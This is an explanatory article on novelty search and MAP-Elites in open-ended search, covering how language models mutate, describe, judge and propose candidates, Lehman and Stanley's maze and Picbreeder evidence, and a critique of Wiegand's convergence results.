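# Novelty and interestingness as targets in open-ended search with language models

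## How novelty search and MAP-Elites work, and where language models enter

Open-ended search is a family of methods in which a program keeps producing new things and building on the ones that differ from what it already has, instead of closing in on a single best answer. These can be robot designs, computer programs, stories, mathematics problems or training tasks for other software. Researchers call a process open-ended when it can keep producing things that are new and meaningful to an observer. The standard examples are biological evolution and human technology. Much of the present work descends from novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley first described in 2008, and MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune set out in 2015. Since 2022, researchers have used language models for more and more of the work in these searches.

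### Candidates, variation and selection

Both methods are forms of evolutionary search, which is modelled on breeding. A candidate is one possible solution, written in a form that the program can alter, such as a list of numbers that sets a robot's leg lengths or the text of a short piece of code. The program begins with a batch of candidates, usually random ones, and tests each. It then picks some as parents (selection), makes altered copies of them (variation), tests the copies and repeats the process, often for hundreds of thousands of tests. Most papers use biological terms, which Mouret and Clune (2015) explain for newcomers in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The written description of a candidate is its genome, a random change to the genome is a mutation, a mixture of two parents is a crossover, and a candidate's score is its fitness.

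Selection needs a standard, usually an objective. An objective is a fixed score, set before the search starts, that measures how good each individual candidate is. If the objective is speed, the search keeps fast robots as parents and discards slow ones.

This works well enough when a chain of small improvements leads to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that ambitious goals often have no such chain. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. Any score for progress would reward pulling, but escaping requires first pushing the fingers further in. Pushing is a stepping stone, a find that leads to later, more valuable finds, often without resembling them. A search that selects only for progress discards such finds. Lehman and Stanley proposed selecting candidates for being unlike earlier ones instead of scoring progress.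 In their maze experiments, this led to the exit more reliably than rewarding closeness to it.

To reward a candidate for being unlike earlier ones, the program has to keep a record of them. This record, called the archive, stores the finds that a search builds on and compares new candidates with.

### Measuring what is new

Lehman and Stanley compare candidates by what they do, because two control programs can differ in every number and still drive a robot into the same corner. Comparing their numbers would make them look like two discoveries. The few measured features used to judge whether two candidates are alike make up the behaviour descriptor (also called a "behaviour characterization" or "feature descriptor"). For the maze robots, the descriptor was the coordinates of the place where the robot stood when its time ran out, regardless of how it got there.

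The experimenter picks the descriptor, and nothing in the algorithm determines which one is right. In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) instead divided each robot's run into five equal periods and recorded whether it mostly faced north, east, south or west in each, which gives 4⁵, or 1,024, possible behaviours. Two robots that reach the same spot by different routes count as one behaviour under the first descriptor and usually as two under the second. Under the second, a robot that solves the maze and one that never gets near the exit can also count as the same behaviour, because they can share a set of headings.

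With a descriptor in hand, novelty becomes a distance. The novelty score of a candidate x is the mean distance from its descriptor to those of its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ is the next nearest, and so on. The experimenter fixes k in advance. Lehman and Stanley look for neighbours in both the archive and the current batch of candidates, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with the archive alone.

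Suppose the descriptor is a single number, the archive holds behaviours at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and k is 2. A new candidate at 3 has its nearest neighbours at 2 and 1, at distances of 1 and 2, so it scores their average, 1.5. A candidate at 6 has its nearest neighbours at 2 and 10, each 4 away, so it scores 4. The program favours the candidate at 6 as a parent and adds it to the archive. If a second candidate then appears at 6, its nearest neighbours are 0 and 4 away, so it scores 2. It behaves identically to the first but scores half as much because the archive has grown. An objective such as walking speed would give both the same score, however late in the search they appeared.

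In Lehman and Stanley's version, a candidate enters the archive only if its novelty exceeds a set minimum. With a minimum of 3, the first candidate at 6 in the example would enter, but the candidate at 3 and the second one at 6 would not. Pugh, Soros and Stanley instead add every candidate and, once the archive passes 2,500 entries, delete those with the lowest novelty. Either way, the archive roughly records where the search has been, and selection pushes the search away from the crowded areas.

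In the example, a candidate at 30 would score 24 and one at 1,000 would score 994, so on an endless line the highest score would go to whichever candidate lies furthest out. Lehman and Stanley respond to this problem by arguing that practical domains are seldom endless. A robot can do only what physics and its body allow, and a vast number of different genomes produce the same few behaviours. They describe a two-legged robot that at first can only fall over. Novelty search rewards it for falling in new ways, but these soon run out, and then the only way to do something new is to stay upright for a while. The argument depends heavily on the domain, which they acknowledge by recommending the method for problems where constraints limit the possible behaviours.

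### The MAP-Elites loop

Novelty search as described does not measure how well a candidate performs, so a robot that falls over in a new way can score as high as one that walks. Quality-diversity search also measures quality, but only compares similar candidates, to build a collection whose members differ from one another and are each good of their kind. MAP-Elites, the most widely used method of this type and one of the simplest, divides the space of descriptors into cells and keeps the best candidate found for each cell.

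Mouret and Clune give the example of a search for fast robots of every height and weight. The descriptor is the pair (height, weight), and quality is speed. To keep the grid small, suppose a robot counts as tall if it is over 50 centimetres and heavy if it is over 5 kilograms, which makes four cells. The program first generates a few random designs and files each in its cell. Suppose these are a short, light robot with speed 5, another short, light one with speed 3, and a short, heavy one with speed 2. The first two belong in the same cell, so the program keeps only the faster one. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the robot in it, measures the copy's speed, height and weight, and finds the cell where the copy belongs. If that cell is empty, the program stores the copy there, however slow it is. If the cell already holds a robot, the program replaces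 it if the copy is faster and discards the copy otherwise.

Here are four turns of the cycle, with made-up numbers:

| Turn | Parent | New robot | Short, light | Short, heavy | Tall, light | Tall, heavy | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | three random designs | 5 | 2 | empty | empty | 7 |
| 1 | short, light (5) | tall, light, speed 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | empty | 8 |
| 2 | short, heavy (2) | short, heavy, speed 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | empty | 10 |
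| 3 | short, light (5) | short, light, speed 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | empty | 10 |
| 4 | tall, light (1) | short, light, speed 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 | empty | 12 |

On the first turn the program keeps a very slow robot because it has no other tall, light one. On the third it discards a robot four times as fast because that robot's cell already has a better occupant. On the fourth the slow, tall robot becomes the parent of the fastest robot so far. A search for speed alone would probably have discarded the slow robot long before then. A good occupant of one cell may descend from an occupant of a distant cell, and Mouret and Clune give this as one reason why the method often finds a better single solution than searches that look only for the best one.

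The last column holds the QD score, the usual yardstick for such searches. Pugh, Soros and Stanley define it as the sum of the quality values of the best candidates in all filled cells, with an empty cell counting as zero. After the fourth turn it is 7 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 12. In the smallest of their mazes, with 1,024 cells and at most 1,000 points for a robot, a perfect archive would score 1,024,000. *GAE* (2026), which applies MAP-Elites to scientific programs, points out that the replacement rule guarantees that the QD score never falls, since a newcomer either fills an empty cell or beats the occupant. (Strictly, this needs quality values that are never negative. A robot with speed −3 in an empty cell would lower the sum.)

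The total alone doesn't show how many cells are filled or how good the best candidate is. One robot with speed 12 and three empty cells would also score 12. For this reason, Lim, Flageat and Cully (2024) also report both of these figures in *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity*. In the earlier example, they are 3 filled cells and a best speed of 7.

The tall, heavy cell may stay empty, perhaps because no such robot can move or because the search never finds one that can. The program cannot aim for that cell, because nobody knows beforehand which design will land there. It can only alter a design, measure the result and see where it falls. The basic version of MAP-Elites also doesn't favour the emptier regions of the grid when it picks parents. It draws from all occupied cells with equal probability, and variety builds up because a filled cell stays filled.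 Later systems often do more to encourage variety. *SceneDesigner3D* (2026) arranges furniture in simulated rooms and assigns each layout to a cell by the quarter of the floor where each large piece stands. It raises a layout's chance of becoming a parent with a bonus of 0.03 if the layout opened a new cell and 0.01 if it improved an old one.

### Four jobs for a language model

The researcher has to supply every part of this loop. For walking robots, the parts are easy to write as code: random changes to some numbers, a simulator that reports height and weight, and a clock. Short stories are harder, because random changes to the letters produce gibberish and nobody has a dependable formula for whether a story is closer to horror or to romance. A language model can help because the researcher can describe the task in ordinary words. It can take over four jobs in the loop, and a given system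 may use it for one or several of them.

Language models are most commonly used to vary candidates. In language-model mutation, a model produces a new candidate by rewriting or continuing existing ones. Evolution through Large Models (Lehman and colleagues, 2022) applied this to programs that design walking robots. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) evolves mathematics problems for training a language model and uses the same model to rewrite them. In one problem, a fog bank covers 9 miles of a city every 256 minutes, so it takes 2,048 minutes to cover the full 72 miles. When prompted for a new setting only, the model moved the fog to an experimental field and changed miles to kilometres, and the answer stayed at 2,048. When prompted for new mathematics, it changed the fog's starting speed and made the fog slow down along the way, which changed the answer to 384.

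Mouret and Clune's program mutates candidates at random and cannot aim at an empty cell, whereas Lim and colleagues have a language model try to. Their prompt lists a sample of the archive, one candidate per line, with its quality, its descriptor and the numbers that define it. The last line gives only a quality about 20 per cent above the best one shown and a target descriptor, such as that of an empty cell, and the model completes it with a candidate to match. The candidate may well miss the target, but the program still measures it and files it by the measurement. The variation is now guided by information about where to look, which comes partly from the model's training. *DEI* (2026) concludes that each language model has its own distribution of likely programs, so running many copies of one model in parallel adds only the variety of random sampling.

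A model can also describe candidates, which means deciding which cell they belong in. Röpke and colleagues' archive has one cell for each kind of setting, from a list that people drew up beforehand. A larger language model read the starting problems and sorted them, placing the fog bank over the city under "Environmental". A model can also set the axes along which candidates are sorted. Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, start from a written instruction, such as to open a drawer by at least ten centimetres. GPT-4o then writes code for a set of descriptors, each specifying what to measure and when, along with three alternative quality functions and a test for success. After a short trial, the program keeps the quality function whose archive holds the most successes. Setting the axes gives a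 model more influence than sorting along axes a person has set, though both count as description.

People have the most doubts about using language models as judges. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, asked a model whether a text was good and computed the text's quality from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, used a "model of interestingness", a language model prompted to judge which tasks or finds people would consider new and worthwhile. In Röpke and colleagues' system, quality depends on how often the model in training solves a problem, rather than on a model's opinion. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the quality is p(1 − p), which is zero for a problem that the model always or never solves and highest, at 0.25, for one that it solves half the time.

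Finally, a model can propose the next task for a learner to attempt, which matters when no list of tasks exists in advance. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the archive consists of tasks that a simulated robot has either learned or failed at. In one run, the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The model was shown these tasks and proposed a bridge with both features, which the robot also learned to cross. The robot had less success pushing a box on a moving platform, and later platform tasks in that run involved no pushing. The archive has no grid and no fixed number of places to fill. In response to a second prompt, a model compares each proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive, and the program drops any proposal that the model does not rate as interestingly new.

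Few systems give all four jobs to a language model. Garrabé and colleagues let a model write the descriptors and the quality functions but still create new robot motions by adding random noise to numerical parameters. *SceneDesigner3D* does the reverse, using Claude Opus 5.5 to rearrange the furniture and a fixed rule about floor quarters to sort the layouts. The rule for entering a cell has hardly changed since 2015. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), language-model agents design and run their own experiments, but a program still enters a cell only if the cell is empty or its current program is worse. *MadEvolve* (2026) lists MAP-Elites among the core components of AlphaEvolve, Google's system for discovering algorithms. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a page by the French computing laboratory LORIA, reports that Meta used MAP-Elites to find prompts that make its Llama 3 model misbehave.

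### Two questions

It is unclear whether a search without a fixed objective is still optimization, with a target in place of the objective, or something else. A search's target is whatever outcome it in fact tends towards, whether or not anyone wrote it down as an objective. Novelty search has no objective, yet in every round it favours the candidates with higher novelty scores. MAP-Elites uses a fixed score, but only to compare candidates within one cell. Its QD score never goes down, although no step of its loop computes that score.

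The other question is whether the direction a search settles into belongs to the designer, the language model, or the people whose writing trained the model. The designer chose the descriptor, or at least the prompt. The model may have produced the candidates, sorted them and selected which to keep. To the extent that the model learned what counts as interesting, it learned this from the writing of many people who had no part in the search.

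## The case that search without an objective is not optimization

Lehman and Stanley hold that novelty search is not optimization in the usual sense. Most of their case is against objectives. They argue that a fixed score is a poor guide to anything ambitious, and their evidence comes from simulated robots and from pictures that visitors to a website bred for fun. This could be true even if novelty search were optimizing something else, so they also need an argument about what novelty is, and the one they give is much shorter.

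### Deception

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, start from the difficulty of scoring early candidates. Nearly all of them fall far short of the goal, so a score that only registered success would not distinguish between them. Experimenters therefore score candidates by their resemblance or closeness to the goal. This assumes that a candidate that looks more like the goal needs fewer changes to reach it. Where the assumption fails, selection leads the search to a "local optimum", a candidate that scores higher than all its slightly altered copies but is still far from the goal. Researchers call this deception.

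Scoring two-legged robots by distance travelled can steer a search away from walking. At first the robots can only fall over, so the best are those that fall the farthest, and better falls do not turn into walking. Swinging the legs back and forth is a useful step towards walking, but the search discards a robot that does this if it falls sooner as a result.

Deception should get worse as the goal gets more ambitious. The flatworms among our ancestors looked nothing like people, so a breeder selecting flatworms for resemblance to humans would not have known which to keep. Lehman and Stanley quote John Stuart Mill, who called it a fallacy to assume that the conditions of a phenomenon must resemble the phenomenon.

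Experimenters usually try to overcome deception by keeping the population varied, scoring several things at once, or breaking the task into graded steps. Lehman and Stanley reply that grading the steps requires knowing the stepping stones beforehand, and that the other remedies still follow a score that may mislead the search. They leave open whether any method that relies on such a score alone can succeed. Their argument is somewhat circular. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve it in a reasonable time, so deception can't also explain the failure. Testing the idea requires a problem whose dead ends can be seen whether or not the search succeeds, such as a maze.

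### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley reported the maze experiments in 2008, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, and again in their 2011 journal paper. The figures for the two main mazes are identical in both papers, so this is one experiment, and the later paper adds further tests.

A small neural network steers each simulated robot, using the distance to the nearest wall in six directions and the rough direction of the exit. The search starts with very simple networks, then alters them and adds connections. Each robot has 400 time steps and succeeds if it finishes within five units of the exit. A run keeps 250 robots at a time and ends after 250,000 tests.

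The experiment compares three ways of choosing parents and keeps everything else the same. Objective-based search scores a robot higher the closer it finishes to the exit. Novelty search scores a robot by the novelty of its finishing place, with k set to 15. The third method assigns scores at random. In all three, the program checks whether a robot has reached the exit, but novelty search uses that check only to decide when to stop.

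The medium maze has dead ends close to the exit. In the hard maze, a robot has to move well away from the exit before reaching it. The journal paper adds a version of the hard maze with two outer walls removed.

| Maze | Novelty search | Objective-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs, 18,274 tests on average | 40 of 40 runs, 56,334 tests on average | 21 of 40 runs |
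| Hard | 39 of 40 runs, 35,109 tests on average when successful | 3 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 runs | 2 of 100 runs | not tried |

In the hard maze, closeness to the exit guided the search no better than chance. The algorithm could solve the maze, since it did so almost every time when it selected for novelty.

A further test separates two possible causes of this success. Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search with the robot's distance from the exit as the behaviour descriptor, so the program used the same measurement as objective-based search but favoured unusual distances instead of short ones. It solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for objective-based search (or 4, the figure the paper gives when it makes this comparison), so rewarding difference helps even with the same information. Novelty search had solved the maze in 39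 runs with the robot's finishing position as the descriptor. The rest of the advantage came from the experimenters' choice of that descriptor, which distinguishes two robots that end up equally far from the exit in opposite corners.

The descriptor did not need to be precise. When the program recorded only which of 16 large squares a robot finished in, it still found the exit, but took about three times as many tests. Recording 200 points along the route instead of only the endpoint made no significant difference.

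Removing two walls made much more difference. Outside the maze there is unlimited empty floor, and a robot that wanders off at a slightly different angle counts as new even if it has learned nothing about corridors. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 runs of 100, which is not significantly better than 2. This supports Lehman and Stanley's advice to use the method where constraints limit the possible behaviours. The 39 successes came inside closed walls, where the exit is one of a limited number of places to stop, so a search that keeps reaching new places should eventually reach it. They show that this can happen in a practical number of tests, but not that novelty search can find one particular thing in an unbounded space.

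The book chapter has a broader test on 360 randomly generated mazes, using short programs instead of neural networks. The shortest routes through the mazes ranged from 10 to 100 squares. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than either of the other two methods and benefited more from extra time. All three methods got worse as the routes grew longer, and beyond about 80 squares none of them solved more than a few mazes reliably. In a walking task, where the goal was to travel as far as possible in 15 simulated seconds, novelty search averaged 4.04 metres over 50 runs, compared with 2.88 for objective-based search. Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is simply better. Nothing in the method favours refining a solution once it has been found, so they suggest using an ordinary objective-based search to tune its best results.

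### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, had no goal equivalent to the maze's exit, which exists even if novelty search ignores it. Visitors saw 15 pictures, picked the ones they liked and received altered offspring of those, repeating this for as long as they wanted. They could then publish the result, and anyone else could start from a published picture, which the site called branching.

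A small network of mathematical functions generated each picture. The network takes a point's position and its distance from the centre and returns the point's brightness (and, in colour pictures, its hue and saturation). Some functions tend to produce symmetry and others repetition, so even random networks produce something more orderly than static. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) shows that these random pictures still look like nothing in particular. The faces, fish and butterflies came from people's choices.

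Branching allowed lineages to grow much longer than a single user's session. By August 2010 the site held over 7,500 published pictures. The average session lasted about 20 generations, but the average picture had 151 generations behind it, spread over nearly ten published ancestors. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley puts the total after seven years at almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users. Users contributed very unevenly, and one had published more than 2,500 pictures by 2010.

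The best-known picture on the site is a skull that took 74 generations to produce. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so the people who chose them could not have been working towards a skull. According to Lehman and Stanley, even the close ancestors of most complex pictures do not resemble the final object. Visitors who wanted a particular kind of picture often failed to get it and found the site frustrating.

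Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then tried to evolve six Picbreeder pictures on purpose. They used the site's own software but replaced the visitor with a program that scored each picture by how closely its grey values, and the changes between neighbouring points, matched the target. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 pictures per generation instead of the site's 15.

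| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it | Average generations in those runs | Connections in original network | Connections in matching networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – | 75 | – |
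| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – | 57 | – |

The software had drawn every one of these pictures before, so Woolley and Stanley can rule out that it is incapable of drawing them. Even the networks that successfully matched the crescent had nearly four times as many connections as the original, because the program had built up the likeness piece by piece. Woolley and Stanley expect such networks to be worse starting points for further evolution.

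They argue that a better measure of likeness would do more harm than the one they chose, even if theirs seems crude. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a score that measures likeness to an eye more accurately penalizes those ancestors more heavily.

Their results fit less well with the claim that a score becomes useless because its target is ambitious. People reached the warp in only five generations, and its network is smaller than the eye's, yet no run matched it. Neither lineage length nor network size predicts which targets the runs failed to match.

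The comparison also has a flaw that Woolley and Stanley partly acknowledge. People found the skull once, without looking for it, and the researchers chose it as a target afterwards. Had the users wandered elsewhere, some other picture would have been on the list. To show that undirected search is the better way to reach this skull, someone would have to restart Picbreeder many times and count how often the skull came back. Woolley and Stanley themselves call it virtually impossible to evolve the skull again from scratch, even for a person. They reply that the achievement to explain is the steady supply of interesting pictures, of which the skull is one. That is a fair reply, but it changes the yardstick from reaching a given picture to producing pictures that people like, and people's liking was what drove Picbreeder in the first place. The experiment took away the human judges at the same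 moment as it introduced a target, so it can't tell how much of the failure is due to each. (Researchers have since run Picbreeder with models making the choices.)

### Stepping stones

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman argue the general point that the steps towards a great achievement rarely resemble it, so nobody can recognize them by measuring progress towards it. In their view, objectives work for modest aims, but for ambitious ones it is better to collect whatever is new and interesting in its own right, because some of it will lead to something valuable. This means giving up control over what the search finds. The 2011 book chapter already describes this possible trade-off: a search can aim at a modest goal, or it can turn up many interesting things that nobody specified or perhaps even wanted.

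Their largest examples are natural evolution, mathematics, art and technology, none of which has a final goal. They argue that a process with one fixed goal would stop innovating, because it would either get stuck, if the goal is deceptive, or reach the goal and have nothing left to do. They also deny that reproduction is evolution's objective in any useful sense, since large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly than single-celled ones. This is a good reason to doubt that a single score has risen over the whole history of life, but a weaker reason to doubt that selection optimizes anything locally, because a whale doesn't compete with bacteria for the same resources.

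Picbreeder's statistics give the thesis mixed support. Secretan and colleagues report that most top-rated pictures did not have top-rated parents, so a site that kept only top-rated pictures would have lost many of the later ones. But a top-rated picture had about four times as many top-rated children as the average picture (0.37 against 0.09). This may be only because about four times as many users branched from the top-rated pictures.

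A more general weakness is that most of this evidence is retrospective. Tracing the ancestors of a success turns up unlikely stepping stones but leaves out the far more numerous oddities that led nowhere, so it is little help in estimating how likely an oddity is to lead to success. Experiments can provide better evidence. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, cite POET, a 2019 program that evolves simulated terrains together with the agents that have to cross them. POET occasionally moves an agent trained on one terrain to another, and some agents eventually crossed terrains that could not be solved by training on them directly.

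Novelty is only a rough measure of promise. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2013), Woolley and Stanley returned to the mazes and let a person pick promising robots while novelty search supplied new ones to choose from. This was three to four times as efficient as novelty search alone, and eight to ten times as fast in wall-clock time. The person could also use ordinary optimization of a score, so the study isn't a pure test of search without objectives. Still, it suggests that human judgments of promise contain information that a distance between descriptors lacks.

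### Open-endedness needs an observer

In their early papers, Lehman and Stanley defined open-endedness as the continual production of novelty. They also saw that a search could meet this definition without producing anything of interest. For example, a maze search can continue forever after reaching the exit, producing robots that each stop in a slightly different spot. Hughes and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, offer a definition meant to exclude such cases.

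They imagine a system that produces a sequence of artifacts (designs, proofs, game strategies) and an observer who tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error the observer makes about artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
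- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose an observer sees only the first artifact and predicts the later ones. If the expected error is 2 for the second artifact, 3 for the third and 4 for the fourth, and keeps rising in this way, the sequence is novel. If the expected error for the fourth artifact falls from 4 to 3 to 1 as the observer sees one, two and then three of its predecessors, the sequence is learnable so far.

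A television that shows random static fails the test. The observer soon learns the statistics of the static, and after that, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the television remains surprising, but it isn't learnable because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Neither condition includes a goal or a measure of how good an artifact is. Both depend on the observer, and Hughes and colleagues call the choice of observer a free parameter of great importance. They illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs new but can't learn from them, a student of aerospace engineering finds them both new and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft finds nothing new. They account for interestingness through the error measure, which determines which features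 the observer tries to predict. The observer must fix this measure in advance, without knowledge of the system. Hughes and colleagues treat human observers as the most important, for reasons of usefulness and safety.

The definition supports Lehman and Stanley less than it may seem to, because it doesn't mention goals and so doesn't rule them out. Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, which trained to win at Go and beat the best human players. Human experts kept finding its successive strategies surprising and kept learning from them, which is all the definition requires. A system can therefore be open-ended to an observer while it pursues an ordinary objective. Hughes and colleagues also say that open-ended systems often lack well-defined objectives, and that steering one towards an objective without ending its open-endedness is an unsolved problem. Both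 claims are about existing systems and don't follow from the definition.

### What the position claims

Critics say that a search that rewards novelty has an objective, namely novelty. Lehman and Stanley invite this criticism by writing in the journal paper that novelty search "explicitly maximizes novelty". In the book chapter they answer that objectives, as their field uses the word, describe where in the space of possibilities the search should go, whereas novelty favours no particular region. Novelty depends on what the search has already found, changes constantly, and is largely unrelated to the experimenter's actual goal. They add that scientific language should make distinctions easier to draw, and that calling both kinds of incentive "objectives" hides a real difference.

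An objective assigns a candidate a value that depends on that candidate alone, whereas a novelty score also depends on the archive. The position is that no score of a single candidate, fixed in advance, decides what the search keeps and builds on. This is true of novelty search and of Picbreeder as a whole, although any one Picbreeder visitor may have had a firm idea of what they wanted. It is only partly true of MAP-Elites, which uses such a score within each cell.

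The claim applies only to scores of single candidates. A score of the whole archive, such as how much of the maze floor it covers, might still rise throughout the search, and convergence results for novelty search bear on this. The claim also doesn't cover much else that experimenters fix in advance. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley chose finishing position as the descriptor, and they write that the novelty measure biases the search and determines the space through which it moves. The walls kept the robots near the exit. On Picbreeder, the designers chose functions that favour symmetry and repetition, and the visitors brought their own tastes. Choices like these can make a search tend towards a predictable outcome even when it has no objective.

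## The case that novelty search optimizes the archive

The computer scientist R. Paul Wiegand argues that a score of the whole archive guides novelty search, even if no fixed score of single candidates does. In his view, each candidate is only a possible addition to the archive, and the search improves the archive. He thinks people conclude that the search has no goal because they watch the candidates, which grow ever more different, instead of the archive.

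Other kinds of optimization also produce sets. An engineer who wants a cheap, fuel-efficient car can ask a program for all the designs that no other design beats on both counts. The program optimizes this set of designs as a whole. Wiegand classifies novelty search as this kind of optimization, so he has to say which property of the archive improves.

### Cover, packing and nets

Wiegand (2020), in *The Objective of Simple Novelty Search*, studied a stripped-down version of the method. The program picks a random member of the archive, makes an altered copy and adds the copy if its novelty score exceeds a minimum. Wiegand found that such an archive tends towards an ε-net, a term from the theory of nearest-neighbour methods. The definitions use a distance ε (epsilon):

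- An archive is an ε-cover of a space if every point in the space lies less than ε from some member.
- It is an ε-packing if every two members lie more than 2ε apart.
- It is an ε-net if it is both an ε-cover and an (ε/2)-packing, so that no point is as far as ε from the nearest member and all members are more than ε apart.

A good cover leaves no large holes, and a good packing has no near-duplicates. Suppose the descriptor is where a robot stops in a 10-metre corridor, and ε is 3 metres. A net then needs a largest hole below 3 metres and a packing figure above 1.5 metres.

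| Robots in the archive stopped at | Largest distance from any point to the nearest member (cover) | Half the smallest distance between members (packing) | Net for ε = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 | 4 | 4 | No, the middle is empty |
| 1, 5, 9 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 5, 5.5, 9 | 2 | 0.25 | No, two members nearly coincide |

A program can build a net without computing either figure. Suppose it admits a robot only if the nearest member is more than 3 metres away. All members are then more than 3 metres apart. In a corridor of fixed length, eventually no further robot qualifies, so every point is within 3 metres of a member. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, built an archive this way from the 65,536 possible strings of 16 binary digits, requiring any two members to differ in at least four places. It filled up at 478 strings, and the last few took the longest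 to find.

Novelty search usually averages the distances to several neighbours, however, and Bowman and Grindrod point out that this can violate any packing requirement. In the corridor, with members at 1, 5 and 9 and k = 3, an exact copy of the robot at 1 has neighbours at distances of 0, 4 and 8. Its score of 4 is above the minimum of 3, so it joins the archive and the packing figure drops to zero. Copies can't accumulate indefinitely, since a fourth robot at the same spot would score zero. The cover half of the argument still holds, because if the average distance to three neighbours is at most 3, the nearest is no further than that. So in a bounded space the standard rule leads to an archive without large holes, but not necessarily to a net.

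Filling the archive may take far longer than any real run. Bowman and Grindrod measured how much of a region the balls around archive members filled. Their archive filled 43 per cent of a disc in two dimensions, but only 0.5 per cent of the region in six, where the best possible arrangement fills 37 per cent. *BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021) reports that most descriptors in the literature have fewer than eight dimensions, but even six are enough to leave an archive far from full.

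### The population experiment

The stripped-down program lacked something that ordinary novelty search has, a population of current candidates separate from the archive. Wiegand (2021), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, put it back to see whether the search would still converge. (*Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* carries a copyright line of 2020 but came out on 1 April 2021.)

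A candidate in this experiment is a list of five numbers with no upper or lower limit, and a mutation adds a small random amount to each, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The program measures distances between the lists themselves, because there is no robot whose behaviour it could compare. Wiegand considers this harmless when the question is only whether an objective exists. In each generation, a few parents produce a larger batch of children. A child enters the archive if its average distance to the three nearest archive members exceeds 0.45. The program then compares the children with one another and makes the most isolated ones the next parents.

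Wiegand tested seven combinations of population sizes, from 2 parents with 8 children to 16 parents with 32, and a control that drew parents directly from the archive. Each ran for 50 trials of 500 generations. Wiegand counted the search as converged once the estimate of packing exceeded the estimate of cover, and interprets this as the point where new members only fill in the interior of the archive and the search no longer discovers anything. All seven population versions converged within 500 generations. The control did not, so Wiegand extrapolated its curves to estimate when it would.

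The problem is that the paper estimates packing as half the *largest* distance between members. By its own definition, every two members must be more than 2ε apart, so it should use half the *smallest* distance. Half the largest distance measures how wide the archive is, not how crowded it is. It is 4 in all three corridor archives above, including the one with two robots almost on top of each other.

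That undermines the finding and may even reverse it. A new member inside the archive's outline can't increase the largest distance between members. If the estimate keeps rising, as Wiegand reports, the outline is still expanding, which is what people who call novelty search divergent would expect. The versions that "converged" soonest may be the ones that spread fastest. "Maximum" can't be a slip for "minimum" either, because the smallest distance between members can never rise as members join, and the reported packing does rise.

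Wiegand also reports that cover stopped improving, a result that doesn't depend on the packing estimate. Wiegand estimates cover by scattering random points over a box that runs from −50 to 50 on each of the five axes, then taking the largest distance from any of them to the archive. A run with 2 parents and 8 children produces 4,000 children. Even if all of them joined the archive, balls of radius 1.25 around them would fill less than a hundred-thousandth of that box. But the cover axis in the paper's plot ends at about 1.25. The plotted values must therefore come from a much smaller box or use a different unit, so it is hard to say what their levelling off means.

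The design also omits much of what drives novelty search toward new areas. In Wiegand's population version, the archive does not affect which individuals become parents, so selection does not penalize a population for returning to areas it has already explored.

So the experiment doesn't show that novelty search converges in an unbounded space. The filling-up argument supports Wiegand's view better, but it only works in a bounded space.

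### Even sampling and varied offspring

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, argue that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of behaviour space, and they checked this model on a classic novelty-search experiment. Intuitively, candidates score low in crowded regions and high in sparse ones, so selection keeps moving them towards sparse regions until the differences even out. This would be very useful, because a program can only write genomes and cannot sample behaviours directly.

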